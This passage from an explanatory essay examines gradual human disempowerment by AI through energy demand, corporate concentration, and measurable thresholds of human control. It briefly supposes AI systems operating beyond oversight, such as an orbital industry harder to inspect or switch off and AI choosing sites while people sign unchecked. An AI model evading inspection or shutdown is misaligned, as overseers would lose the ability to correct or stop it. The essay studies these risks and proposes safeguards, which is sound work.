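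Ownership may also fail to preserve power when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge gives the example of the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position, but entrepreneurs overtook them. The example best illustrates relative disempowerment, because many aristocrats remained wealthy.

### More supply, on Earth or in space

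High prices might bring in enough new supply to prevent this. In the example with 100 units of energy, people would lose nothing if the supply grew to 380. Energy is plentiful in principle, since the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight and the world's electricity use averages about 3.5 terawatts.

Steady doubling would use up even this surplus surprisingly soon. Data centers drew an average of about 0.047 terawatts in 2024, and forecasts for 2030 imply that this will double roughly every five years. At that rate, their power use would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth after 22 doublings, or about 110 years. Growth will almost certainly slow long before then, but anyone whose argument relies on expanding supply also has to explain why demand would stop growing.

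In the near term, how quickly supply can grow matters more. In the PJM region, four auctions in a row with high capacity prices have brought in little new supply. A power plant that opens in seven years won't help a family that can't afford electricity this winter. Some resources, including fertile land and the flow of a river, hardly expand at all.

Growiec and colleagues mention in a footnote that the conflict over resources might not arise if the AI economy operated entirely in space, which some people apparently consider likely. Computers in orbit would have sunlight without occupying farmland or evaporating river water, but their owners would have to launch them, repair them and get rid of heat without air or water to carry it away. Even if this became cheap, moving to orbit would help only with absolute disempowerment. An industry in orbit could still dominate the economy, and it might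 be harder for governments to inspect or switch off.

### Power over other people

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, think the greatest risk from AI is that it concentrates wealth and power in a few companies, whose owners then use their money to override what most people want. They support local campaigns against data centers but worry that these distract from the larger problem. AI companies can lose many of the local fights without serious harm, and the campaigns seem to succeed most often against speculative projects that might never have gone ahead.

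The market for business software alone is about twice US companies' spending on data centers in 2026. Schneier and Sanders think these companies want to capture the value of whole industries, including medicine and teaching. They also suggest that the construction boom may pass as smaller models begin to run on people's own phones and computers. If so, land and water would matter less, but the companies might be just as powerful. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties also worry about concentrated power.

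This describes 2026 better than the production web does, since the executives who decide what to build and the donors who pay for campaigns can be identified. The difference may matter little to everyone else. Growiec and colleagues note that profits going to autonomous AI affect inequality within a country in the same way as profits going to foreigners.

Governments could break up the largest companies to spread power among more people, but this could also intensify the competition that Critch blames for the whole process. An agreement among a few companies to slow down would relieve the competition but leave those companies in charge.

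One way to tell which problem a country has is to ask whether the people at the top could stop. If a chief executive can slow the company down and keep the job, people still hold the power, however few they are. If investors replace any executive who slows down, and more patient investors lose their money to rivals, then nobody can really stop. One problem could also lead to the other, because a small group of owners might hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with each other.

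### How far present electricity use is from any of this

If data centers used 6 percent of a country's electricity, a little more than they do in the United States, their consumption would have to double four times to match all other use, assuming other use stayed constant. It would then equal 96 percent of the country's current total, compared with 94 percent for everything else. At one doubling every five years, that would take 20 years. Starting from the worldwide share of 1.5 percent, it would take six doublings, or about 30 years. In Ireland, where the share is 22 percent, it would take less than two doublings.

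Reaching equality would not prove that people had lost influence. In this example, the country generates 90 percent more electricity, and everyone else uses as much as before. Aluminum smelters already use more than half of Iceland's electricity, yet Icelanders still govern the country. Much of the computing would also benefit people, so a hospital that moved its records to a data center would show up in the figures as a gain for machines.

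In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI gaining power from people losing it, which this comparison conflates. He asks what each means and what would have to be true for the first to cause the second. Electricity use is at best a rough measure of AI's growth, and it doesn't show who decides how to use the results. Low electricity use could also be falsely reassuring, because AI systems might make most of a government's decisions while using very little of it.

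### Thresholds that people could observe

More useful measures would show whether people can still redirect resources when they want to. The table lists some possible measures, inferred from the arguments above.

| Question | Sign that people have control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses power first in a shortage? | Data centers do, in practice as well as on paper | Utilities black out homes to keep data centers running |
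| Can a majority stop expansion? | Votes to stop take effect and survive lawsuits | Voters keep choosing to stop, and construction continues |
| Who approves new sites? | People who understand the plans and sometimes refuse | AI systems choose and pay for sites, and people sign without checking |
| Who funds the government? | Mostly people, through taxes on work and spending | Mostly AI companies, through taxes on profits |
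| Can ordinary families afford necessities? | Necessities take a steady or falling share of income | The share rises for years while the economy grows |

Texas's law on disconnecting large users, as written, puts the state on the reassuring side of the first row. A severe shortage would test that, since officials can waive a rule in an emergency. Even then, disconnecting a data center wouldn't show much if it had its own generators, because it would lose little. An elected government might also openly decide to keep a data center running because hospitals rely on it, much as Taiwan chose chipmakers over farmers during a drought. That wouldn't necessarily be a loss of control, since voters could reverse the decision later. It would be more worrying if officials wanted to disconnect the data centers but couldn't, because contracts forbade it or essential services would fail.

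A test of majority rule has to specify whether the majority is local or national. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, can stop a large project there, while Hill County, Texas, gave up its moratorium when a developer sued. Neither case shows whether a whole country could stop expanding its AI infrastructure. A fair national test would be whether, when a clear majority wants to halt expansion, the legislature passes a law to do so, the courts uphold it, and the country's total capacity stops growing within about five years. The five years allow time to finish buildings already under construction.

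Singapore probably came closest to stopping when it paused new data centers in 2019, but it later allowed more. The government made that decision without a popular vote, and the industry was much smaller then. A country that stopped today might also fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. If so, a successful national vote would protect people only as long as their country could resist outside pressure.

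### Whether people could go back

Crossing one of these thresholds would be a warning, but people might still be able to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who hand decisions to AI may still keep the right to make the final decision, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. All of these have to work in practice, since a legal right to replace a system is of little use if nothing else can do its job.

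The same article describes a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, restrict and interrupt them. According to the article, neither side of the gap has an agreed unit, and a growing gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be.

Time may be easier to measure. For any service that relies on AI, one can ask how long it would take to restore the service without AI, and how long people could manage without it. An operator can switch off a data center in minutes. If the data center only makes videos, its users lose some entertainment. But suppose it schedules a country's food deliveries, training enough people to take over would take two years, and shops hold a week's worth of food. Switching it off at once would then be a disaster, even if the law allowed it. The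 country could still phase the system out over several years, as long as it had people who could train the new workers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of knowledge to disappear early. Once people believe AI will take over a job, they have less reason to learn it and companies have less reason to teach it, so skills can decline before AI can replace them. Physical infrastructure is often easier to recover, since a substation built for a data center can serve a town or a factory. A country could find out how much skill it has lost by running some essential services without AI for a few days each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators.
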